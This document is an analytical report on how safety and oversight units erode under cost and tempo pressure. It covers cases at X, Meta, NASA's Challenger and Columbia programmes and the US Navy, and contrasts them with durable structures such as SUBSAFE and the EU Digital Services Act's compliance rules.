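Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. The best staffing figures come from X's compulsory answers to a legal notice from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The Commissioner published the answers in January 2024.

| Staff worldwide | At the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
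| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X's trust-and-safety workforce shrank by 30 percent worldwide and by 45 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. Most of those who remained were contractors handling individual cases. X lost a far larger share of the engineers who build and repair the tools that detect abuse. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap begins similarly.

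X also took longer to respond to reports of hateful content, with the median time rising by 20 percent for public posts and 75 percent for direct messages. X had no reason to exaggerate these increases, but response times don't measure whether moderators made the right decisions, and a change in the number or type of reports could explain part of the delay.

Musk cut Twitter's staff because he wanted lower costs and fewer restrictions on speech, not because of operational tempo. He told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. Trust and safety seemed partly protected at first. Its head, Yoel Roth, said the first layoffs took about 15 percent of the department, compared with about half of the company. Roth resigned a few days later, and by May 2023 the company had lost about the same share of its safety engineers as of its employees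 in general.

### Hate speech before and after the purchase

In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues measured English-language hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing known slurs from five random five-minute periods each day, then used Google software that rates the toxicity of text to filter out posts unlikely to be hateful. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. They also sampled posts containing common words such as "thing" to check whether the platform had simply become busier.

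| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| – with homophobic slurs | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| – with racist slurs | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| – with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

The increase in hate posts does not depend on a single event. It was still 44 percent without the worst week, which coincided with a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. But the hate sample contained only about 3,000 posts, or roughly 40 a week. Posts with transphobic slurs made up about a twentieth of hate posts before the purchase, so their large percentage increase is measured from a base of very few sampled posts.

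X's main defence was that fewer people were seeing hate speech, even if users posted more of it. Musk said in December 2022 that views of such posts were falling, and the company promised "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which correlated fairly well with views in 2023. Total likes on hate posts rose, mostly because there were more posts, while likes per post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7. The rise in total likes is evidence against X's claim, but it doesn't prove that X's algorithm favoured hate.

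The comparison with ordinary posts is less reliable for likes. The paper reports that likes on ordinary posts rose 4 percent in its introduction and 24 percent in its results, while its weekly averages imply 32 percent. Likes on hate posts rose by more than any of these figures, but how much more is uncertain.

Hate speech was already rising just before Musk took over, so the staff cuts cannot explain how the increase began. Users may have expected looser rules, and the US midterm elections followed soon after the purchase. X also reinstated suspended accounts and, in April 2023, removed specific protections for transgender people from its rules. Even a fully staffed team would remove fewer posts under more permissive rules. Hickey and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about the cuts.

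Other counts also found increases, but of different sizes. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that hate speech doubled right after the purchase. Science Media Centre Spain notes that they attribute much of the difference to a slur about intellectual disability, which they dropped from the later study because people often used it as a general insult. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that slurs against gay men rose 58 percent and slurs against transgender people rose 62 percent, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. X sued the group over lost advertising, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024. X did not immediately reply when The Independent asked about the 2025 study.

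### Absorption at Facebook

Facebook's civic integrity team worked on how the company's products affected elections and politics. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company dissolved the team and moved its staff into other groups. Frances Haugen, a former member who later leaked internal documents, said managers had behaved as if the danger ended with the election. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger central one to apply its methods to other problems, such as health misinformation.

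Rosen's argument has some force. Tools for finding networks of fake accounts are useful well beyond elections, and a central team can share them across the company. But a separate team has a leader whose main job is to argue for its concerns, whereas in a larger group those concerns must compete with other priorities. Some of the rioters who attacked the US Capitol five weeks after the change had organised on Facebook, but that doesn't show that the reorganisation mattered, partly because Facebook had also relaxed some of its emergency election measures.

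Facebook broke up the team after its busiest period, when the team appeared to have succeeded. This looks more like complacency than overload. The MIT model of NASA includes a similar loop, in which success leads managers to move resources elsewhere. In 2022 Meta also disbanded its responsible innovation team, which had examined new products for potential harm, and again said that other teams would continue the work.

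### Automated product reviews at Meta

For years, Meta's product teams could not release an update until human assessors had approved it. The assessors checked for risks to privacy and to minors, and for the spread of false or violent content. They therefore had a form of stop authority, which the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff lacked.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. Under the new process:

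1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system responds at once with a list of risks and requirements.
3. The team checks that it has met the requirements, then launches.

People still review some projects, for example when a project involves new risks or the product team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

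Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, provided people still checked the systems. Automating routine reviews could also give assessors more time for difficult ones. Suppose assessors receive 100 projects a week and spend an hour on each. If 90 are routine and software can handle them safely, those changes go out sooner and the assessors have ten hours for each of the other ten.

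This works only if the company keeps its assessors and sorts projects correctly. The documents show that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including youth risk and AI safety. Zvika Krieger, who ran the responsible innovation team until 2022, pointed out that product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises". A team that misunderstands a risk, or would rather not discuss it, may describe its project so that it avoids human review. Meta's audits of automated decisions could reveal how often this happens if the auditors examine more than the questionnaire.

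Five months later, in October 2025, Meta dismissed the staff who might have used the extra time. It cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which drew on reporting by The New York Times. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told employees that standard automated reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than individual manual ones. That may be true for routine checks, where people are inconsistent, but standard questionnaires don't anticipate unfamiliar harms.

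This case has the clearest link to operational tempo of those discussed so far. Allyn and Bond describe competition with TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason for the change, and employees saw it as a victory for product developers. Politics may also have contributed, since the new process came soon after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was seeking better relations with Donald Trump.

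Meta has since made similar changes to moderation. APC reports that the 8,000 people Meta laid off in May 2026 included integrity staff. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, and Meta planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November, employees told The Guardian that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff and that the AI systems misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English.

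Meta replied that its latest systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta and the employees could both be correct, because an average over all content can improve while decisions in less common languages get worse. Results broken down by language would help settle the matter. The employees also complained that they could no longer find anyone to correct a mistake, which an error rate does not measure.

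### What the 2026 trials revealed

Several American trials in 2026 made internal disagreements at Meta public. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California.

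Meta suspended Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery after outside experts warned of possible harm to girls, but Zuckerberg later lifted the ban. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer said that all 18 experts Meta had consulted raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026). A former executive who had overseen responsible innovation testified in Tennessee that Zuckerberg brushed aside her concerns about the filters (Law360, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). She also described Meta's employees as generally well intentioned about safety.

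Zuckerberg said in a deposition that he overruled them because he cared about people's freedom to express themselves and had found the examples of harm anecdotal (Fortune, 2026). Meta allowed users to make the filters but did not recommend them, a compromise he called reasonable, according to the Daily Journal. An executive can legitimately reject expert advice when the evidence is weak. But Zuckerberg's standard required the reviewers to prove harm before Meta would restrict a feature, and solid proof is rarely available until many people have used the feature.

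The testimony about Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, which suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session, concerned business metrics more directly. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, found that only about two in every 1,000 teenage users took up such features. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that staff considered switching the reminder on by default, but the company refused because it expected its core metrics to suffer. Volichenko said several levels of managers would have had to explain any fall in the metrics to their superiors.

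A reviewer inside a product organisation may find a problem, measure it and propose a remedy, but still depend on managers whose performance the remedy would hurt. The wellbeing team had good access to information but no independent way to get a decision.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later advised Instagram as a contractor, testified that major changes needed Zuckerberg's support. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). He also conceded that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of them well qualified, and that he had lacked access to some resources as a contractor.

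Plaintiffs choose documents that show ignored warnings, so the trial records show that Meta overruled its staff on particular questions, but not how often it did so. The suspension of the filters shows that critics could sometimes win, at least for a while.

Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August for $17 billion, about 8 percent of its 2025 revenue. It agreed to introduce pauses and a hard daily time limit for children, and to stop sending them notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states obtained stronger measures than the default reminder that Instagram's own staff had asked for and been refused.

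Such cases may also discourage companies from studying harm. *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an essay warning that corporate lawyers are learning that "ignorance is safer than inquiry". The concern is reasonable because internal research was important evidence against Meta. A company that never asked how many teenagers used the break reminder would have had no embarrassing figure to disclose. Rules that require companies to investigate risks would make ignorance less advantageous, since failing to investigate would itself be a violation.

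### Do legal duties and financial losses protect safety work?

One hypothesis is that safety work lasts when a law requires it or the company would lose money without it, while work that depends on goodwill disappears first. Facebook's civic integrity team, Meta's responsible innovation team and Twitter's council of outside safety advisers fit this well. No law required them, and none of them still exists.

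US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they become aware of it. X said it sent the centre 850,000 reports in 2023, more than eight times as many as in 2022, despite its staff cuts. The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse or a lower threshold for reporting. X had told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that the share of abuse material it detected before anyone reported it fell from 90 to 75 percent in the three months after Musk's purchase, though it said detection later improved.

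The law also requires platforms to report the material they find but generally does not require them to look for it. Platforms can decide how much to include in a report, as Fallon McNulty of the National Center testified in New Mexico. According to MLex, McNulty described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports to the center in 2024 but noted recent improvement.

Meta's encryption of Messenger is the strongest counterexample. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company cannot scan it for abuse. In 2019 Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, called the plan "so irresponsible" (Paul and Horwitz, 2026, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*). She also wrote that the company was making "gross misstatements" about its ability to keep users safe, BusinessWorld reports. Meta went ahead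 with the plan even though, according to IBTimes UK (2026), employees warned in 2023 that 7.5 million reports of child sexual abuse a year could disappear.

Encryption protects private conversations from criminals, governments and Meta itself, and a company could reasonably choose it after weighing the drawbacks. But the reporting law did not prevent Meta from adopting it, and Meta could obey the law and keep its reporting team even as the team received far fewer cases.

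Privacy review at Meta has the most detailed legal protection. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 imposed a $5 billion penalty and stricter conditions:

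- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and document its decisions.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy.
- Designated compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only that committee can remove them.
- The chief executive and the compliance officers must each certify compliance to the FTC every quarter.
- An outside assessor examines the programme every two years.

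These conditions gave the privacy programme a protected reporting line, a legal basis and an outside body that receives its findings. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on the programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. The reviews have continued, but the order did not stop Meta from automating most of them and dismissing many reviewers. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* notes that Meta merged one affected team into its Regulatory Compliance Programs group. The name suggests that legal obligations now determine which risk work Meta keeps.

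Twitter was under a similar FTC order, which the agency had strengthened in May 2022. Twitter's chief privacy, security and compliance officers all resigned two weeks after Musk took over. The order still seems to have affected at least one decision after the officers responsible for it had left. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote to Congress in 2024 that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. She wrote that long-serving employees did not allow this, which kept the company from violating the order.

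There is less evidence about financial losses, because companies seldom publish staff numbers for their payment-fraud teams. In principle, a company has good reason to keep a team that prevents stolen-card purchases, since it may have to refund them. It has less financial reason to prevent scam advertising, because users lose the money and the company keeps the advertising fee.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected internally that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Reuters also reported that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. Meta called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad, and denied that the 0.15 percent figure was a hard limit. If Reuters is right, measuring a loss does little to protect a safety team when people outside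 the company bear that loss.

The hypothesis therefore holds in a limited form. Legal duties tend to preserve the task they require, such as filing a report or documenting a review. They do much less to protect the staff and access needed to do it well, as was also the case with the Pentagon's two civilian-harm statutes. Financial losses may protect safety work more reliably, but only where the company itself has to pay.

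### Article 41 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to protect both safety teams and the reviews they carry out. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children, elections and public health, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

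Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function that is independent of its operating departments and has enough authority, standing and resources. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body, usually the board of directors. The head can warn that body about risks or violations, and the company cannot remove the head without its approval. The compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies its risks and takes reasonable measures against them. They also advise staff and cooperate with regulators.

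This arrangement would make it harder for a product manager to get rid of a troublesome reviewer, but it offers less protection against the owner or the board. The FTC order leaves it to a committee of independent directors to remove Meta's privacy compliance officers, whereas Article 41 leaves removal to the people who manage the company. The compliance head also has no authority to stop a launch, so a board can hear a warning, launch the product anyway and risk a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

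The Act also requires a yearly independent audit of the company's duties, including its compliance function. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and Article 41 makes the compliance function responsible for organising and supervising the audit. Auditors can easily confirm that a compliance head exists and reports to the board. Judging whether the board listens is much harder, unless they examine what it did after receiving warnings. A favourable audit is therefore better evidence that a unit has survived than that it has an effect.

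So far, enforcement has focused on what platforms do rather than how they organise compliance. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million for misleading users with paid blue check marks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, so X's management had known about the objections for well over a year. Outsiders cannot tell whether X's compliance officers failed to press for changes or managers overruled them.

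Later cases are closer to pre-launch review. In January 2026, after users had produced sexualised images of real people with X's AI system, Grok, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. In February the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling could harm users, including children. The law required both companies to have a compliance function whose tasks included ensuring that such assessments took place.

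The law may still have slowed the loss of human reviewers. According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta would keep decisions about products and data for EU users at its European headquarters in Ireland when it automated its reviews elsewhere. Article 41 is not given as the reason in the documents, and EU privacy law could also explain the arrangement.

In the clearest case of the Act stopping a product, the pressure came from the regulator. In April 2024, without first submitting a risk assessment, TikTok introduced a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. Within days TikTok suspended it voluntarily, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU.

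## What accident inquiries found at NASA and in the US Navy

Official accident investigators can question managers and read internal records that outside researchers rarely see. Two inquiries at NASA found that safety offices had lost staff, money and standing long before the accidents. In the US Navy, surface ships sailed with expired training certificates before two fatal collisions in 2017. The submarine force, by contrast, has run two safety programmes for more than 60 years.

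### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring seal in one of its boosters had failed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had warned the night before that cold weather could cause such a failure. Company executives and managers at NASA's Marshall centre rejected the engineers' calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre.

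The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol the night before the launch, and none was on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

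NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a headquarters staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25 percent of the time and the other for 10 percent. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Most of the safety offices at the Kennedy launch site reported to the managers who prepared the shuttles for flight.

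After four test flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982. It then reorganised several safety offices or cut their staff, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. But more flights meant more hardware to inspect and more faults to trace. The commission found that Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the flight rate rose. The faster schedule did not cause the staff cuts; NASA's belief that the shuttle was a mature vehicle encouraged both.

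In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring its centres to report most safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. Martin Raines, the safety director at the Johnson centre there, had submitted the change. He later said the old requirements were not productive for an operational shuttle. A safety office can evidently reduce its own access to information when its leaders share the operators' view of the risk.

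The O-rings then began to fail more often. Only one of the first nine flights had damage or leakage at the type of joint that later destroyed Challenger, compared with more than half of the next 16. Nobody had assembled these figures. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that if anyone had, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Marshall sent Johnson only one copy of its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985, and it went to an engineer in flight control.

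High tempo had a more direct effect in the last weeks before Challenger's launch. The previous shuttle mission landed ten days before the launch, with a serious brake failure and more O-ring erosion. NASA had not evaluated either problem in its review for the next flight. The commission concluded that if the programme could not deal with such problems between flights, it was "moving too fast" or needed a stronger safety organisation.

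The commission thought an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. That is plausible for the O-ring trend, because NASA already had the data and only needed someone to compile it. It is less convincing for the launch decision, because managers had overruled engineers who knew the joint well and might also have overruled a safety representative who had no authority to stop the launch.

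Outside advisers had not caught the problem either. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA on hazards after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint in detail. The panel had a legal basis and considerable independence, but it covered so many subjects that it could easily miss the joint.

### Columbia

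On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for money and were "largely silent" in discussions of the foam. The investigators had expected a vigorous safety organisation, because NASA had promised one after Challenger.

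The headquarters safety office that NASA created after Challenger still lacked direct authority over the centres' safety staff. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. One official at Johnson held safety posts for the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and so had to independently assess their own work. At Kennedy, NASA had absorbed the safety staff into the department that prepared shuttles for launch.

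The shuttle programme's budget also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that the programme's workforce fell by 40 percent too. From 1996 NASA transferred much of the responsibility for safety to a contractor, and it cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. By the time of the accident, 4,222 items on the shuttle's hazard list could each lead to the loss of the vehicle and crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

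These cuts explain the decline better than the launch rate does. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle flew 87 missions in the almost 15 years between its return to flight and the loss of Columbia. That is about six a year, compared with nine in 1985. NASA's leaders chose to save money on the shuttle, partly to pay for cost overruns on the International Space Station. Schedule pressure still mattered, because NASA wanted to deliver a section of the station by a fixed date and had fewer people to do the work.

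During Columbia's flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to see whether the foam had damaged it. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have shown the damage. The board argued that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", since managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

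The team resorted to a computer model that its users had little experience with. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The engineers' findings took 40 minutes to present at one meeting, but the senior managers running the mission heard about them for only three minutes. Emails from other worried engineers never reached those managers. After hours, some engineers simulated landings with a burst tyre, which the board took as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the issue officially.

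Managers told the board that they could not have done anything about the damage anyway. The board replied that they had reached this conclusion without studying the question. Hindsight makes such decisions look worse than they did at the time, but several of the board's organisational criticisms predate the accident:

- In 1990 congressional auditors warned that the centres' safety offices were not fully independent because of how NASA funded them.
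- In 1999 a team of experts, reporting after several close calls, warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk.
- In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, which would have amounted to stop authority.

In 1996, however, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had concluded that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. It reviewed the contract while NASA was still implementing it, before the effects of losing experienced staff could show.

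### NASA's reforms since 2003

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal). The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

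In October 2003 the chairman of the House science committee said NASA's first proposals fell "significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. Former members of the safety advisory panel complained, in a statement reproduced by NASA Watch (2003), that NASA and its allies in Congress had found it easier to "get rid of those raising the alarm" than to fund the shuttle properly. They had a grievance because they had lost their posts, but the decline in the shuttle's funding supports part of their complaint.

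NASA then appointed the technical warrant holders whom the MIT researchers modelled. It later dropped the warrants, and technical authority now runs to headquarters through separate lines for engineering, safety and health. An official on one of these lines can escalate a disagreement past a programme manager.

In 2003 NASA founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), whose engineers carry out their own tests and analyses for risky projects. This addressed the lack of independent testing that Vaughan had criticised. NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* describes the centre as still doing independent testing and assessments. It has survived for more than two decades, but a list of completed assessments does not show how often they changed managers' decisions.

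An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations required before the next flight, BTW Media reports. NASA launched anyway in July 2005, and another large piece of foam came off the tank. NASA then stopped flights again to redesign the tank. All 22 flights from July 2005 until the shuttle's retirement in 2011 returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance that the next 22 would all succeed without any improvement.

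If the risk was one in 57 per flight, a run of 87 successes like the one before Columbia had about a one in five chance of happening. A fairly dangerous vehicle could produce that record by luck, so managers who took it as proof that the risk was small were misled.

Some of the conditions of the 1990s have returned. The safety advisory panel's latest annual report, which NASA announced in February 2026, lists the workforce, budgets and technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that the panel thinks contracts for commercial services have blurred responsibility for safety. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel stressed that technical authority must remain strong and independent as NASA relies more on private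 companies.

NASA's safety panel has lasted for almost 60 years. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed its criticism in February. By October, the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, 2026). The panel can advise the administrator and Congress, but NASA can fly even if the panel objects.

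### The 2017 collisions

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both ships were based in Yokosuka, Japan.

The Navy checked these ships through a certification system rather than a single harm-review unit. Crews had to qualify in areas such as seamanship and air warfare and renew their certificates before they expired. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony to the Senate on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described how this system had weakened.

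The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed overseas throughout, so the share of the fleet on deployment rose from 30 to 36 percent. The Navy also doubled the number of ships with home ports abroad, from 20 in 2006 to 40, because ships based there could spend more time on operations. They gained much of that time by giving up training, according to the planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers.

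| Share of planned time | Ships based in the United States | Ships based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Kept ready after deployment | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan had to "train on the margins", Navy personnel's term for training during operations or in the short gaps between them. In January 2015, 7 percent of the certificates held by cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier. A GAO analysis that CNN (2017) obtained found that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates in seamanship and two kinds of warfare. The television station KJRH reported in its version of the story that the most common reason given was the operational schedule.

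Ships could still sail because commanders used waivers called risk assessment and mitigation plans. The U.S. Navy has since acknowledged that many ships at sea were operating under these plans without the proper training or equipment. A waiver can be sensible if a ship misses one exercise and makes it up the next month. But if the schedule leaves no time for training, the ship will probably need another waiver, and waivers become routine. This is a form of bypass, since the certification rules stayed in force while ships sailed without meeting them.

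This is the clearest case so far of tempo eroding a check. The number of expired certificates rose over more than two years as ships went from one task to the next, though nobody had ordered the Navy to abolish certification and no incoming leader had opposed it. The chief of naval operations, Admiral John Richardson, said that demand for ready and certified ships exceeded supply, according to Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) reached a similar conclusion. In a Navy statement carried by American Security Today, an official summarised its main finding as pressure that led commanders to "rationalize declining standards". Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance when she described it at NASA.

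Tempo was one of several causes. Budget caps from 2011 hit the Navy hard, and it had already cut crew sizes in the early 2000s to save money, without analysis to support the change. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. According to The Maritime Executive, a Navy report found in 2009 that the drive for efficiency was damaging readiness. Commanders could also have reduced the tempo by deploying fewer ships as the fleet shrank.

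The Navy had received a specific warning about Japan. In May 2015 the GAO recommended a sustainable schedule for ships based overseas. The Defense Department agreed and said it had drawn one up, but in August 2017 the schedule for cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review. By then the department had implemented one of the 14 recommendations Pendleton listed. The GAO had good data and reported to Congress, but it had no authority to order the Navy to keep ships in port.

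Another explanation is that the crews were at fault. The Navy's investigators found that Fitzgerald's sailors had neglected basic navigation and watch-keeping, and Richardson called both collisions preventable, according to Professional Mariner. Poor training could have caused those errors, so the two explanations are compatible. But the expired certificates alone do not prove that it did. Eight of the 11 ships in Japan had expired certificates, so two ships picked at random would both have them about half the time.

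The Navy cancelled all the waivers in October 2017. A four-star fleet commander must now be told about any ship that operates outside the rules. This makes exceptions more visible and more embarrassing to request, which should discourage routine use. But the fleet commander is also responsible for operations and may feel the same pressure to let the ship sail.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that ice then blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints during its last shipyard stay, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 joints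 were substandard in total.

Less than two months later the Navy founded SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices. A programme manager handles cost and schedule and must ensure that the submarine meets the safety requirements. A technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work.

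When a shipyard finishes a new submarine or a major overhaul, the programme manager gathers the records and the other two offices review them. The manager then presents them to a senior official, with both offices represented. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. A second review follows after sea trials. The Columbia board noted that when SUBSAFE began, each submarine had to limit its depth and manoeuvres until it was recertified. Such limits make stop authority easier to use, because the Navy can restrict a submarine without taking it out of service.

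SUBSAFE depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed welding forms, pressure tests and records of where each part came from. Without these records the Navy will not certify a submarine, even if the work was good. The builder therefore has to prove that the submarine is safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The requirement also gives a busy shipyard a reason to do the checks on time, because missing paperwork delays delivery.

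Auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine. They also periodically examine every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including shipyards, contractors and the headquarters that runs the programme. Once a year, staff at that headquarters watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Few of them can remember Thresher sinking in 1963, so the training reminds them of the danger after decades without a loss.

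### Naval Reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear plants on American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve the director's authority, and Congress later wrote the order's provisions into law.

The law gives the director of Naval Reactors more protection than it gives the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme. Bowman (2003) explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the director serves for eight years, has the rank of four-star admiral and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. Such a long term means a director can outlast the officials who set the Navy's priorities. The director is also responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from research and design to disposal,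 and has a say in choosing its operators.

Naval Reactors does not have SUBSAFE's three-way division. Its director at the time, Admiral Frank Bowman, was also its chief safety officer. The engineers who own the technical requirements, rather than a separate office, are responsible for safety. The important separation is between Naval Reactors and the fleet. Naval commanders decide where a ship goes, but its crew must run the reactor within limits that Naval Reactors has set.

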